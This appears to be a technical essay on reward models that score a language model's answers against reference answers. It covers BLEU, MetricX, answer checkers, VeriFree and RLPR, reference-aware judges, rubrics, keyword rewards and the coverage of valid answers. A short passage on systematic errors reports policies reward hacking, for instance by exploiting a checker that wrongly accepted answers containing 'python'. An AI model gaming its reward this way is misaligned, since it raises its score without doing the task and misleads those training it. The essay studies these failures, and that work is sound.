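# Reference-anchored reward models and the errors they inherit from references

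## Scoring an answer against a reference

A reference-anchored reward is a number that guides the training of a language model. To compute it, a program compares the model's answer to a task with a reference, which is an answer that a person or a model wrote beforehand. The closer the match, on the developers' chosen measure, the higher the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Developers train models this way on mathematics, translation and open-ended instructions.

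Scoring answers against references began long before reward models used it. Translation is hard to grade because the set of correct translations of any one sentence is "large and usually unknown" (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, *Experts, Errors, and Context*, 2021). Someone who reads both languages can judge a translation directly, but a laboratory has to pay that person again for every new system or version. It pays for a reference only once, and then a program, or a rater who does not know the original language, can compare any number of translations with it. Researchers took the same approach to summarization. *ROUGE* (2004) scores a summary by counting the words and word sequences it shares with "ideal" summaries that people wrote, much as the older metric BLEU does for translations.

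Most of what researchers know about such scores comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions for translation systems and for the metrics that score them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs. The WMT (2026) task description uses the term more loosely, labeling each reference as a human translation, a person's correction of machine output, or a machine-generated "pseudo" reference. A text is therefore called a reference because of how it is used in scoring, and it may not be a good translation.

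### Testing the metric

A metric is useful only if its scores agree with those of competent people. Checking this is called meta-evaluation. Annotators rate a set of translations, the metric scores the same set, and researchers measure how well the scores agree with the ratings.

The human side of the comparison needs care too. The usual standard is MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which trained annotators mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity. In the version that Freitag and colleagues settled on, a major error costs 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor slip of punctuation 0.1. A passage too garbled to annotate costs 25, the maximum. A sentence with one mistranslated word and one clumsy phrase would therefore score 6, and lower is better. The choice of raters turned out to matter a great deal. WMT's crowd workers had put one human translation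 from Chinese last among the nine entries they rated. Under MQM, with professional translators marking the errors, it came second of ten, behind only another human translation. (WMT has since moved most language pairs to a lighter protocol, in which annotators mark errors and then set a slider from 0 to 100.)

Researchers can measure a metric's agreement with human ratings at two levels. At the system level, they average each translation system's scores over a whole test set and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the right order. WMT now uses a refinement, soft pairwise accuracy, which also measures whether the metric separates two systems with about as much statistical confidence as the human ratings do. Both replaced linear correlation, which a single very bad system can inflate.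 At the segment level, researchers check whether the metric correctly orders different translations of the same sentence or paragraph, or correctly ranks them as tied.

A metric can do well at one level and badly at the other. In the 2025 results, GPT-4.1, prompted to grade translations without a reference, had the highest system-level agreement of any entry, 0.849, but only 0.489 at the segment level. The simple metric chrF, which counts character sequences shared with the reference, scored 0.789 at the system level and 0.554 at the segment level. The best segment-level figure was 0.558. Lavie and colleagues included a control model given only the translation, without the original or a reference, and it reached 0.494. They caution that the 2025 texts were unusually long and difficult. Metrics also disagree with each other on individual passages. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General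 Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gives a correlation of 0.44 between xCOMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, and a GPT-4.1 judge for Czech to German, and about zero for English to Bhojpuri.

The metric that agrees best with human judgments might also change with the set of systems being compared. MQM adds together errors of meaning and errors of fluency, and Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) point out in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* that whichever of the two varies more among the systems dominates the human ranking. Metrics sensitive to that aspect then look best.

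### From a score to a reward

A metric and a reward do much the same job, as *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues. The paper tests a three-year-old translation metric on a benchmark built for reward models, the networks that supply rewards in training. Researchers were already using BLEU as a reward by 2016, according to *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for translation.

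The model in training is called the policy. A common way of training it is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task the policy produces a group of different answers (64 in that paper), and the reward function scores each one. GRPO then turns each score r into an advantage, A, by comparing it with the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

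The training step makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. A limit on the size of each update keeps the policy from changing too much at once.

In this example, a policy translates the French sentence "Il pleut des cordes", literally "it is raining ropes", and the reference is "It is raining heavily." The policy produces four translations. The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern that comparing wording would tend to give. The last two columns show what would happen if a reader who knows French scored the translations, ignoring the reference.

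| Translation | Score against reference | Advantage | Reader's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining very heavily. | 95 | +1.67 | 95 | +1.00 |
| It is raining ropes. | 35 | −0.33 | 35 | −1.00 |
| It is raining lightly. | 35 | −0.33 | 35 | −1.00 |
| It's pouring. | 15 | −1.00 | 95 | +1.00 |

Scored against the reference, the group has a mean of 45. The deviations from it are 50, −10, −10 and −30, and the standard deviation is 30 (the square root of 3,600/4), which gives the advantages shown. "It's pouring" is a good translation, but this training step pushes it down three times as hard as either of the wrong ones. Its low score also affects the other answers, because it changes the mean they are compared with. The two wrong translations get a third of the penalty they would have had under the reader's scores.

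An error that shifts every score in a group equally does no harm here. If the metric scored all four answers ten points too low, the mean would also drop by ten and every advantage would stay the same. Advantages depend on the order and spacing of scores within a group of answers to one task, so segment-level agreement is the more relevant figure when choosing a metric as a reward. It is also the lower of the two figures for every metric described above.

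### Why errors cost more in training

In an evaluation, the bad score for "It's pouring" is averaged with thousands of others, and if similar scoring mistakes affect all the competing systems, their ranking may not change. In training, the same score changes the model, so the next group of samples will contain fewer translations like "It's pouring" and more that stick to the wording of the reference. Over many steps, the policy moves toward whatever scores well, including translations that score well by mistake.

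For this reason, the pattern of a metric's errors can matter more than their number. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but a policy can learn to trigger systematic ones. In one experiment they describe, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the share of problems the policy solved on its first attempt fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Learned translation metrics also have such weaknesses. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects failures of one metric, MetricX, that lead to reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without doing the task better. A penalty for differing from the reference is also systematic, and a policy can avoid it by imitating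 the reference.

WMT's data offer a rough outside view of this. Some competing translation systems had been tuned on the same metrics later used to score them. When Lavie and colleagues dropped the systems likely to have been tuned this way, the system-level agreement of COMET22, a popular learned metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of chrF, which few developers now train against, hardly changed. This fits the idea that optimizing for a metric makes it a worse measure. But agreement rose even more for the control model given only the translation, which developers are unlikely to train against, so part of the change may come from comparing a different set of systems.

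### The other "reference"

The training literature also uses "reference" in an unrelated sense, for a model rather than an answer to compare outputs with. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward usually comes from a model of people's preferences, the "reference policy" or "reference model" is a frozen copy of the policy, typically from before this stage of training. A penalty based on how much the two models' probabilities for each word differ keeps the policy close to the copy.

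A training run can have a reference policy without a reference answer, or the reverse. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* that reward models and judges in RLHF typically score answers without a reference answer, so such a run has only a reference policy. In GRPO, the penalty for diverging from the reference policy is optional, and many implementations leave it out, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). A run that checks mathematics answers against a key may therefore have reference answers but no reference policy. From here on, "reference" means the reference answer.

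### Incomplete references and wrong ones

A task's valid set is the set of all answers that a competent reader would accept. If the task is to translate "Il pleut des cordes" into English, the valid set includes "It is raining heavily", "It's pouring" and many others. For a sum whose result is one half, the valid set contains a single value, which can be written as 1/2, as 0.5 or in words.

A reference can be incomplete or wrong. An incomplete reference is right, but it is only one of many right answers. Nearly every reference translation is incomplete. A wrong reference lies outside the valid set, such as "It is raining lightly" or a misprinted answer in an answer key.

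A dispute over WMT's 2019 results suggests that an incomplete reference might mislead even human raters. For German to English, raters compared each translation with a reference and scored the best machine system level with a second human translation. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, suspected reference bias, in which raters inflate scores for translations that resemble the reference and penalize correct ones that differ. The machine's output was much closer to the reference (a BLEU score of 35.9) than the second human translation was (21.9). Toral then asked two professional translators to rank all three texts against the German original. Both preferred the second human translation to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%, and both also preferred it to the reference.

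Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have contributed to the tie. But the experiment both removed the reference and changed the type of rater, since many of WMT's raters were crowd workers, not translators. A third evaluator in Toral's study, who was not a translator, also worked without a reference and still preferred the machine by a wide margin. Some of the original tie may therefore have come from the raters' inexperience.

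### Three claims

People who distrust reference-anchored rewards tend to raise three suspicions together. These suspicions are easier to test separately, so each needs to be stated precisely. "Quality" here means the rating a competent reader would give without seeing the reference.

1. The penalty claim: when the reference is right, a valid answer unlike it earns less than an equally good answer that resembles it. In bad cases the valid answer earns less than a wrong one.
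2. The inheritance claim: when the reference is wrong, an answer that repeats its error earns more than an otherwise identical answer that avoids it, and training makes the error more common in the policy's answers.
3. The ceiling claim: the policy's quality does not rise appreciably above that of the references, even where the same model could have got further with a reward that measured quality directly.

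Any one of these three claims could be true while the other two are false. For example, a checker might compare only final answers, character by character, against a mathematics key that has no mistakes. It would reject 0.5 where the key has 1/2, so the penalty claim holds. But the key has no errors to inherit, and because the checker ignores the working, the policy's solutions can become clearer than those of the person who wrote the key.

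Now suppose the judge is a language model prompted to grade translations, and it accepts any good phrasing and relies on the reference only for names. One reference gets a name wrong, which is a major error, and also contains three clumsy phrases. The policy learns to repeat the wrong name but writes smoothly. Under the MQM weights, its translation gets 5 penalty points and the reference gets 8, so the policy has passed the supposed ceiling despite inheriting the reference's error.

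To isolate the ceiling effect, suppose the references are correct but mediocre. This is realistic, since the English-to-Chinese reference in WMT's 2025 human evaluation ranked between 11th and 13th of 19 entries. Suppose also that the judge gives 1 to any answer at least as good as the reference, however it is worded, and 0 to the rest. The policy improves until it reliably matches the reference. After that, GRPO has nothing left to reinforce, because every answer in a group scores 1 and none is above the average.

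## How a reference answer is turned into a reward

The method developers use to compare an answer with a reference determines which answer earns the highest reward. Some methods give full reward only to a copy of the reference, while others give it to any answer that reaches the same result. One method gives a perfect copy only half the full reward.

This section uses one example throughout, in which a policy has to summarize a news article in a sentence. The reference is "The company cut 300 jobs in March after sales fell." One of the policy's outputs, "After sales fell, the firm laid off 300 people in March", is correct but worded differently. Another, "The company cut 500 jobs in March after sales fell", copies the reference except for the number, which is wrong. A reader who knew the article would prefer the paraphrase, but several of the methods below don't give it the higher reward.

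### Overlap metrics

BLEU measures how much of an answer's wording also occurs in the reference. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, use it directly as a GRPO reward, with this formula:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_N log p_N)

Here p₁ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighboring words, and so on, usually up to sequences of four. The weights w are normally equal and add up to 1, so the exponential term is the geometric mean of the shares. A word or sequence can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating it more often does not help.

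BP, the brevity penalty, keeps very short answers from scoring well. It equals 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the answer. For example, both words of the answer "Sales fell" and its only word pair occur in the 10-word reference, so without the penalty the answer would get a perfect score under a version of BLEU that stops at pairs. With the penalty, it gets exp(1 − 10/2), or about 0.02.

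The table below scores the two summaries with that shorter version, which gives single words and pairs equal weight and ignores case and punctuation. The reference has 10 words and 9 pairs.

| | Paraphrase (300) | False copy (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the answer | 11 | 10 |
| Words that match | 7: after, sales, fell, the, 300, in, March | 9: all except "500" |
| Pairs in the answer | 10 | 9 |
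| Pairs that match | 3: after sales, sales fell, in March | 7: all except "cut 500" and "500 jobs" |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | √(7/11 × 3/10) = 0.44 | √(9/10 × 7/9) = 0.84 |

Because of the wrong number, one word and two word pairs in the false copy have no match in the reference. In the paraphrase, four words and seven pairs have no match, so it scores about half as much. The gap is wider under standard BLEU, because the paraphrase shares no four-word sequence with the reference. That makes p₄ zero and therefore the whole score zero, while the false copy still gets 0.66. Chang and colleagues smooth the counts so that one missing match does not reduce the whole score to zero. ROUGE, which divides by the length of the reference, also scores the paraphrase lower. The paraphrase recovers 7 of the reference's 10 words and 3 of its 9 pairs, while the false copy recovers 9 words and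 7 pairs.

BLEU agrees with people surprisingly often, given this weakness. Chang and colleagues tested it on about 900 pairs of chatbot responses for which users had recorded a preference. With a single reference from a strong model, the preferred response had the higher BLEU score in over 72% of pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed with users in 76.7% of pairs, and choosing the longer response did so in 65.1%. In one pair, the user had asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The preferred response scored 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the preferred one shared the reference's language headings and its figure of 6.1 billion. Models that have never seen a reference rarely produce a near-copy of it with one wrong fact, which may be why BLEU does better on real responses than on the 300-jobs example. Training a policy on BLEU, though,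 rewards near-copies and so could make them more common.

BLEU did worst on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same expression can be written in many ways. It also did worse when the reference was much longer than the responses, since most of the reference's wording then had no match in the response.

A softer version of the same idea compares words by meaning. *Learning from Reference Answers* (Zhao, Zhu and Yang, 2025) uses BERTScore as the reward. BERTScore uses a pretrained network to represent each word in context as a list of numbers, then measures how similar the answer's words are to those of the reference. An answer can then get credit for using "firm" where the reference has "company". But it is also likely to get credit for using "500" where the reference has "300", and a copy of the reference still gets the maximum reward.

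### Learned metrics

A learned metric replaces the counting rule with a network that predicts how a person would rate the translation:

reward = f(source, reference, translation)

In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe a recent example from Google Translate. They built MetricX-25 on Gemma 3, an openly available language model with 12 billion parameters, and replaced its text output with a single number. The input contains the source, the translation, the reference if there is one, the names of the two languages and the type of score wanted. Since MQM counts errors, a developer who uses the predicted MQM score as a reward has to reverse its sign.

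Juraska and colleagues trained the network in two stages on WMT evaluations from 2015 to 2023. It first learned to predict ratings from 0 to 100, mostly given by people without expert training, from only the reference and the translation. It then trained on a mixture of those ratings and MQM scores, with input that always included the source and sometimes the reference too. They always included the source at this stage because the MQM annotators had worked from it and had never seen a reference. They also added artificial bad translations of kinds that real systems seldom produce, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

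So the network reads the reference, but it learns to predict a judgment that people made without one. The paper's example input shows how this can help. The reference for a Czech sentence is "It was like having felt a draught from a grave", and the translation is identical except for the American spelling "draft". By the counting method above, the two texts share 9 of 10 words and 7 of 9 pairs, the same as the false copy with 500 jobs. BLEU therefore gives a spelling difference and a serious factual error the same score of 0.84. A network trained on human ratings can learn to treat the spelling difference as trivial and the factual error as serious, although the method doesn't guarantee it.

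Juraska and colleagues tested such a network with and without references on WMT's 2024 data. The network had the source in both cases, and references added little. With references, segment-level accuracy rose from 54.8% to 55.5% for English to German and from 56.7% to 57.7% for Japanese to Chinese, but fell from 69.3% to 69.1% for English to Spanish.

xCOMET, the other learned metric that appears often in this literature, can also work with or without a reference, and it marks the words it classifies as errors. With either metric, the maximum goes to a translation in which the network predicts no errors. A good reference would normally qualify, and so would many translations unlike it.

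### Answer checkers

In mathematics and some other fields, a long answer ends in a short result. The developer can then ignore everything before it and compare only the results. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, write the standard reward as

R = 1 if y ≡ y\*, and 0 otherwise

where y is the policy's final answer, y\* is the reference, and ≡ means that the two are equivalent. If the reference is 8/5, then 1.6 should also earn 1.

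The policy writes its reasoning and puts its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box. A program extracts the answer, and a checker then determines whether it is equivalent to the reference, using either hand-written rules or a language model. Rules are fast and predictable, but someone has to write them for each type of answer, and they can reject correct answers in forms that nobody foresaw. A language model handles more varied answers, but it takes more compute to run, and the policy may learn to produce wrong answers that the model accepts.

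If the question had been "How many jobs did the company cut?", a checker would rank the two answers correctly. It would extract 300 from one and 500 from the other and ignore the words "firm" and "laid off". This works only because the answer is a single number. No comparable rule could decide whether two whole summaries are equivalent.

*Compute as Teacher* (2025) uses the same formula with a model-written reference, and the policy earns 1 if its final answer agrees with the one in the reference. This reward is reference-anchored in the terms used here because it depends on agreement with a particular answer, although the paper calls the supervision reference-free.

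### The probability of the reference

A checker tests the one answer that the policy happened to write. It is also possible to ask how likely the policy was to write the reference. Zhou and colleagues do this in a method called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning and stops before the final answer. The program inserts the reference there and calculates the probability that the policy would have produced it. In symbols, with x for the question and z for the reasoning,

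R = π(y\* | x, z)

where π(y\* | x, z) is the policy's probability of writing y\* after x and z.

VeriFree's formula follows from the checker's if only one string of characters counts as correct. For a given piece of reasoning, the checker's average reward is the sum, over all the final answers the policy might write, of each answer's probability times its reward. The reference has a reward of 1 and every other answer has a reward of 0, so the sum is the probability of the reference. If that probability is 0.6, a checker gives a reward of 1 to six samples in ten on average, while VeriFree gives 0.6 every time. The average is the same, but VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling a final answer, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this makes the training signal less noisy, or at least no noisier.

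The equivalence fails when the correct answer can be written in several ways. Suppose the reference is 8/5, and after one piece of reasoning the policy would write "8/5" with probability 0.5 and "1.6" with probability 0.4. After another, it would write "8/5" with probability 0.6 and otherwise a wrong number. A checker that accepts both forms would give these average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. VeriFree gives them 0.5 and 0.6, so the reasoning that leads to more mistakes gets the higher reward. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes a unique answer, but report that in practice one reference was enough to teach useful reasoning even where several answers were valid.

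VeriFree also trains the policy directly to write the reference, and weights this part of the update by the same probability. Two earlier methods gave it full weight regardless of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches bad habits. For example, if the reasoning ends with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6, full weight would train the policy to write "6" straight after that reasoning. VeriFree gives the update very little weight in this case, because "6" is unlikely to follow.

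Longer references cause a different problem. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unexpected token can make it tiny. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of probabilities for a three-token reference, (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The products, 0.0063 and 0.0315, differ fivefold because of one unlikely token, which might just be an unusual synonym. RLPR therefore uses the averages, which are nearly equal at 0.54 and 0.55.

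It then subtracts a baseline. Some references are easy to guess from the question alone, so RLPR calculates the same average, r′, with the reference placed immediately after the question and no reasoning in between. The reward is

R = r − r′, limited to the range from 0 to 1

and measures how much the reasoning helped. Both choices mattered in tests on TheoremQA, a set of problems that require scientific and mathematical theorems. The full method scored 55.4. Without the baseline it scored 52.7, and with whole-answer likelihood in place of the average it scored only 33.5.

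Yu and colleagues also compared the probability reward with answer checkers on 50 mathematical and 50 general prompts, each with correct and incorrect responses. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. A rule-based checker reached 0.95 on mathematics but 0.61 on the general prompts, where it missed many correct responses. A model trained as a checker reached 0.92 and 0.69. The probability reward did better than the trained checker on both sets, even with a half-billion-parameter model. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the method is most useful where rules cannot recognize correct answers.

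Averaging the token probabilities can understate a serious error. In the 300-jobs example, suppose that each of the reference's ten words is one token, and that the policy has wrongly concluded that the company cut 500 jobs. Its probability for "300" might fall from 0.9 to almost zero, but this would lower the average by only about 0.09. An unfamiliar phrase elsewhere in the reference could lower it just as much. Multiplying the probabilities would make the error decisive, but would make the unfamiliar phrase decisive too.

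This method scores the policy's reasoning and, unlike the other methods, does not use the policy's own final answer. The reward is highest when, after that reasoning, the policy is certain to write the reference word for word. RLPR still reinforces the whole response, including the final answer, which had no effect on the reward.

### A judge shown the reference

A language model can read a reference more flexibly than a counting rule can. The simplest arrangement gives the judge the task, the answer and the reference, and asks for a rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call this Reference-Likert and rescale the rating to lie between 0 and 1:

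R = rescaled rating(task, answer, reference)

The judge's instructions determine how it uses the reference. Shi and colleagues designed a prompt, RefEval, in which a judge compares two answers and picks the one that better follows the user's instruction. The prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and instructs the judge to check the facts in both answers against it. The judge should also consider how closely each answer matches this "successful" output, prefer brevity unless the instruction asks for an explanation, and ignore the order of the answers. One rule discourages extraneous content that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output". Under this rule, an answer could lose for adding a true and useful fact from the article, such as the company's name.

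To obtain training data from these comparisons, Shi and colleagues sample five answers to each instruction and have the judge compare all ten possible pairs. Each answer's score is the average of its results. The best and worst answers form a training pair, and direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The highest score therefore goes to the answer that does best against the policy's other answers. A copy of the reference would be hard to beat, since the prompt describes the reference as a model of success.

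Before any training, Shi and colleagues tested the RefEval prompt on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers. Eleven openly available models served as judges, and GPT-4o wrote the references. The team gave each judge every pair in both orders. On average, judges using RefEval chose the same answer as people 79.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for a plain prompt without a reference and 73.7% for the team's own reference-free prompt.

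The last figure is the fairer comparison because it separates the effect of the reference from that of better instructions. For example, Llama-3-8B, one of the smaller judges, rose from 60.1% with the plain prompt to 77.5% with RefEval, but 12.2 of those 17.4 points came from the improved prompt alone. An existing prompt that supplied GPT-4o's references with less guidance on how to use them reached 74.0%, only 1.7 points more than the improved prompt without a reference. RefMatch, a variant that tells the judge to choose the answer more similar to the reference, reached 77.7%.

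Stronger judges gained less. Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6% with the reference-free prompt to 85.9% with RefEval, and Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. All eleven judges were weaker than GPT-4o, so the references probably supplied knowledge that many of them lacked. References also raised agreement between the judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

The benefit is far larger when the reference is an answer key. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM and tested it on pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers. It picked the correct response in 59.8% of pairs without a reference and in 91.6% when given the correct answer; guessing would give 50%. Running the judge 32 times without a reference, and using a second model to discard its weaker judgments, raised accuracy only to 63.2%.

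The gain varied with the task. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 99.8%. On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey instructions about form and content, it rose from 59.8% to 75.9%. The difference makes sense if the judge was mostly comparing answers with the reference, since many different texts can obey the same instruction. Liu and colleagues show how valuable a correct reference is to a judge that cannot solve the problem itself, but a judge that depends on the reference so heavily has little protection against errors in it.

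### Criteria and keywords from the reference

Instead of showing the judge the reference each time, a developer can use it once, to write a list of things that a good answer should do. In the main method that Gunjal and colleagues propose, a language model reads the task and the reference and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Another model then checks the policy's answer against each criterion. The reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

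R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. In another version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

A model might produce these criteria from the 300-jobs reference: the summary gives the number of jobs as 300 (essential), dates the cuts to March (important), gives falling sales as the cause (important) and uses one sentence (optional). The weights add up to 2.7. The paraphrase meets every criterion and scores 1. The false copy misses the first and scores 1.7/2.7, or 0.63. Criteria like these rank the two answers correctly because they describe content and don't require particular wording.

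To measure what the reference contributes, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical conversations with different rewards and tested them on 1,000 other conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers with physicians' criteria. Models scored 23.9% when the reward was a judge's plain rating and 31.7% when the judge also saw the reference. Models trained with criteria that a model wrote without seeing a reference scored 32.0%. Those trained with criteria based on references scored 35.9%, about the same as those trained with criteria written by people (34.8%). The reference therefore helped with both ratings and criteria. The comparison between ratings and criteria is less certain, because a benchmark that grades with criteria may favor models trained on them.

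A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious error with minor virtues, which is why the false copy still gets 0.63. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, prevents this by setting the whole reward to 0 if an answer clearly fails an essential criterion. It also divides the criteria by type. For a criterion that a program can check, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the answer and the program compares it with the target. The language model never sees the target, because it might copy it instead of reporting what the answer contained. Criteria that need interpretation go to a judge, which sees a written reference and gives no credit, half credit or full credit.

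A cheaper approach looks for keywords. In RLVRR, which Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, a language model first lists the key points that an answer must address. For each point it then picks keywords from the reference, each one or two words long. Together they make up about 15% of the reference's text. During training, a program finds the keywords in the policy's answer and scores each key point as

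score = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords in the same order in both texts, even if other keywords come in between. The content reward is the average of the key points' scores. With several references (the paper uses three), each key point's score is its best among them.

A second reward covers style. The language model writes short Python programs that test for features of the reference, such as its length and formatting, and gives each program a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards. No model judges the answers during training, and Jiang and colleagues report that a run with these rewards takes only 0.71% more computation than one with random rewards.

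The score now depends on which keywords are chosen. Suppose the first key point in the 300-jobs example is the job cuts, with the keywords "cut", "300", "jobs" and "March", and the second is the cause, with the keyword "sales fell". The paraphrase scores 2/4 on the first point and 1 on the second, an average of 0.75. The false copy scores 3/4 and 1, an average of 0.88, so it still scores higher. If the model had picked only "300" and "March" for the first point, the paraphrase would average 1 and the false copy 0.75. The order of the keywords can matter too. If "300", "March" and "sales fell" were all under one key point, the paraphrase would score only 2/3, because it mentions the sales first.

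*Compute as Teacher*, in which a model writes the references, uses yes-or-no criteria for open-ended tasks. If the reference recommends a change of diet, for example, one criterion can be whether the answer also recommends it. Answers with very different wordings can therefore get the maximum reward, but an answer gets no reward for good advice that isn't in the reference.

### The reference as an opponent

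The methods so far treat the reference as a standard to match. A judge can also treat it as a competitor. The judge sees the task and two answers, one from the policy and one that is the reference, without learning which is which, and chooses the better one. The reward is

R = probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer to the reference

A copy of the reference earns 0.5, because a fair judge has no reason to prefer either text. An answer earns more only if the judge prefers it to the reference.

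Benchmarks already use this comparison to rank models. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, on which Shi and colleagues test their trained models, have a judge compare each model's answers with GPT-4's. On AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, they report that Llama-3-8B scored 25.0 before their training and the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.8, where 50 would mean parity with GPT-4. In GRPO, the same win rate could serve as the reward for each answer. It would stop being informative once every answer in a group beat the reference every time, but by then the model would be better than the reference.

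A judge that treats the reference as a competing answer can't rely on it to establish what is true. Suppose this judge compares the false copy with the reference but has not seen the article. It reads two equally fluent sentences, one with 500 jobs and one with 300, and can only guess which is right. RefEval's judge would mark the 500 as an error because its instructions present the reference as correct. The first judge needs the source, or enough knowledge of its own, to catch the same error. But it has no instruction to favor the reference when the reference is wrong.

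The table sets out what each method reads and what it rewards most.

| Method | Reward | Reads besides the reference | What earns the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap metrics (BLEU, ROUGE) | Share of matching words and sequences | The answer | A copy of the reference |
| Learned metrics (MetricX-25, xCOMET) | Predicted human rating | The translation and usually the source | A translation in which the network predicts no errors |
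| Answer checkers | 1 if the results are equivalent, otherwise 0 | The final answer, sometimes the question | Any answer whose result the checker accepts |
| Probability of the reference (VeriFree, RLPR) | How likely the policy is to write the reference | The question and the policy's reasoning, but not its final answer | Reasoning after which the policy is certain to write the reference |
| Judge shown the reference (Reference-Likert, RefEval) | A rating, or results against the policy's other answers | The task and one or two answers | The answer the judge likes best, with RefEval favoring closeness to the reference |
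| Criteria (Rubrics as Rewards) | Weighted share of criteria met | The task and the answer | Any answer that meets every criterion |
| Keywords and style checks (RLVRR) | Average of keyword and style scores | The answer | Any answer with the right keywords in the right order and the reference's format |
| Reference as opponent | Chance that the judge prefers the answer | The task, the answer and ideally the source | An answer that the judge always prefers to the reference |

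## Valid answers that the references do not cover

How much the penalty claim matters depends on how many valid answers differ from the reference. In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) found that a sentence can have very many valid answers even in grammar correction, where a corrector only has to fix the mistakes and leave the rest alone. One of their sentences, from a language learner's essay, is "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease." Fifty native English speakers corrected it and produced 44 different versions, including "Other relatives may have the same risk of having such a disease" and "Relatives may also be more prone to similar diseases." Only four people wrote the most common version. The chance that two of the fifty, picked at random, wrote the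 same correction is less than 1%.

That sentence's corrections were among the most varied in the study. To find what is typical, Choshen and Abend needed a measure that accounts for how often people write each correction.

### Coverage

For a given sentence, let P(y) be the probability that a person would correct it to y, and let Y be the set of references. Then

coverage = the sum of P(y) over every y in Y

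Coverage is the chance that the next person's correction is already among the references. If 15% of people would write one reference and 5% would write the other, coverage is 0.2. A sentence with a thousand valid corrections can still be easy to cover if nearly everyone writes one of the same two or three.

Choshen and Abend took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from learners' essays. They avoided longer sentences because these tend to contain several errors, and every combination of fixes counts as a separate correction. They collected 50 corrections of each sentence from crowd workers, who had instructions to correct only where necessary and not to improve the style. Fifty samples will miss most of the rare corrections, so the researchers estimated the rest with UnseenEst, a statistical method that geneticists had used to estimate how many variants of a gene remain undiscovered. The averages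 per sentence were:

| Corrections that people would write | Number | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,351 | 100% |
| Those with a probability of at least 0.1% | 74 | 75% |
| Those with a probability of at least 1% | 9 | 58% |
| Those with a probability of at least 10% | 1.35 | 37% |

A quarter of the corrections people write are ones that fewer than one person in a thousand would choose. Many of these could be mistakes. One of the fifty workers, for example, wrote that the relatives "may have be prone to having such diseases". Choshen and Abend therefore asked three other annotators to judge whether the corrections were valid. The rarest were judged valid 78% of the time, and common ones not much more often. The figure of 1,351 is an extrapolation and includes some bad corrections, but removing a fifth of them would still leave more than a thousand.

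The researchers then imagined a perfect corrector, which always gives a valid correction and chooses among them as people do. If the score counts only exact matches with a reference, this corrector's expected accuracy equals the expected coverage. With 20 references per sentence, both are about 0.5, and the twentieth reference adds only 0.004. A looser test, which checks only whether the corrector changed the same words as a reference and not what it changed them to, gives 0.54 with ten references.

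The usual metric for this task, F0.5, gives credit for each edit that matches a reference and penalizes wrong edits more than missed ones. With two references, the standard number at the time, the perfect corrector scores 0.42.

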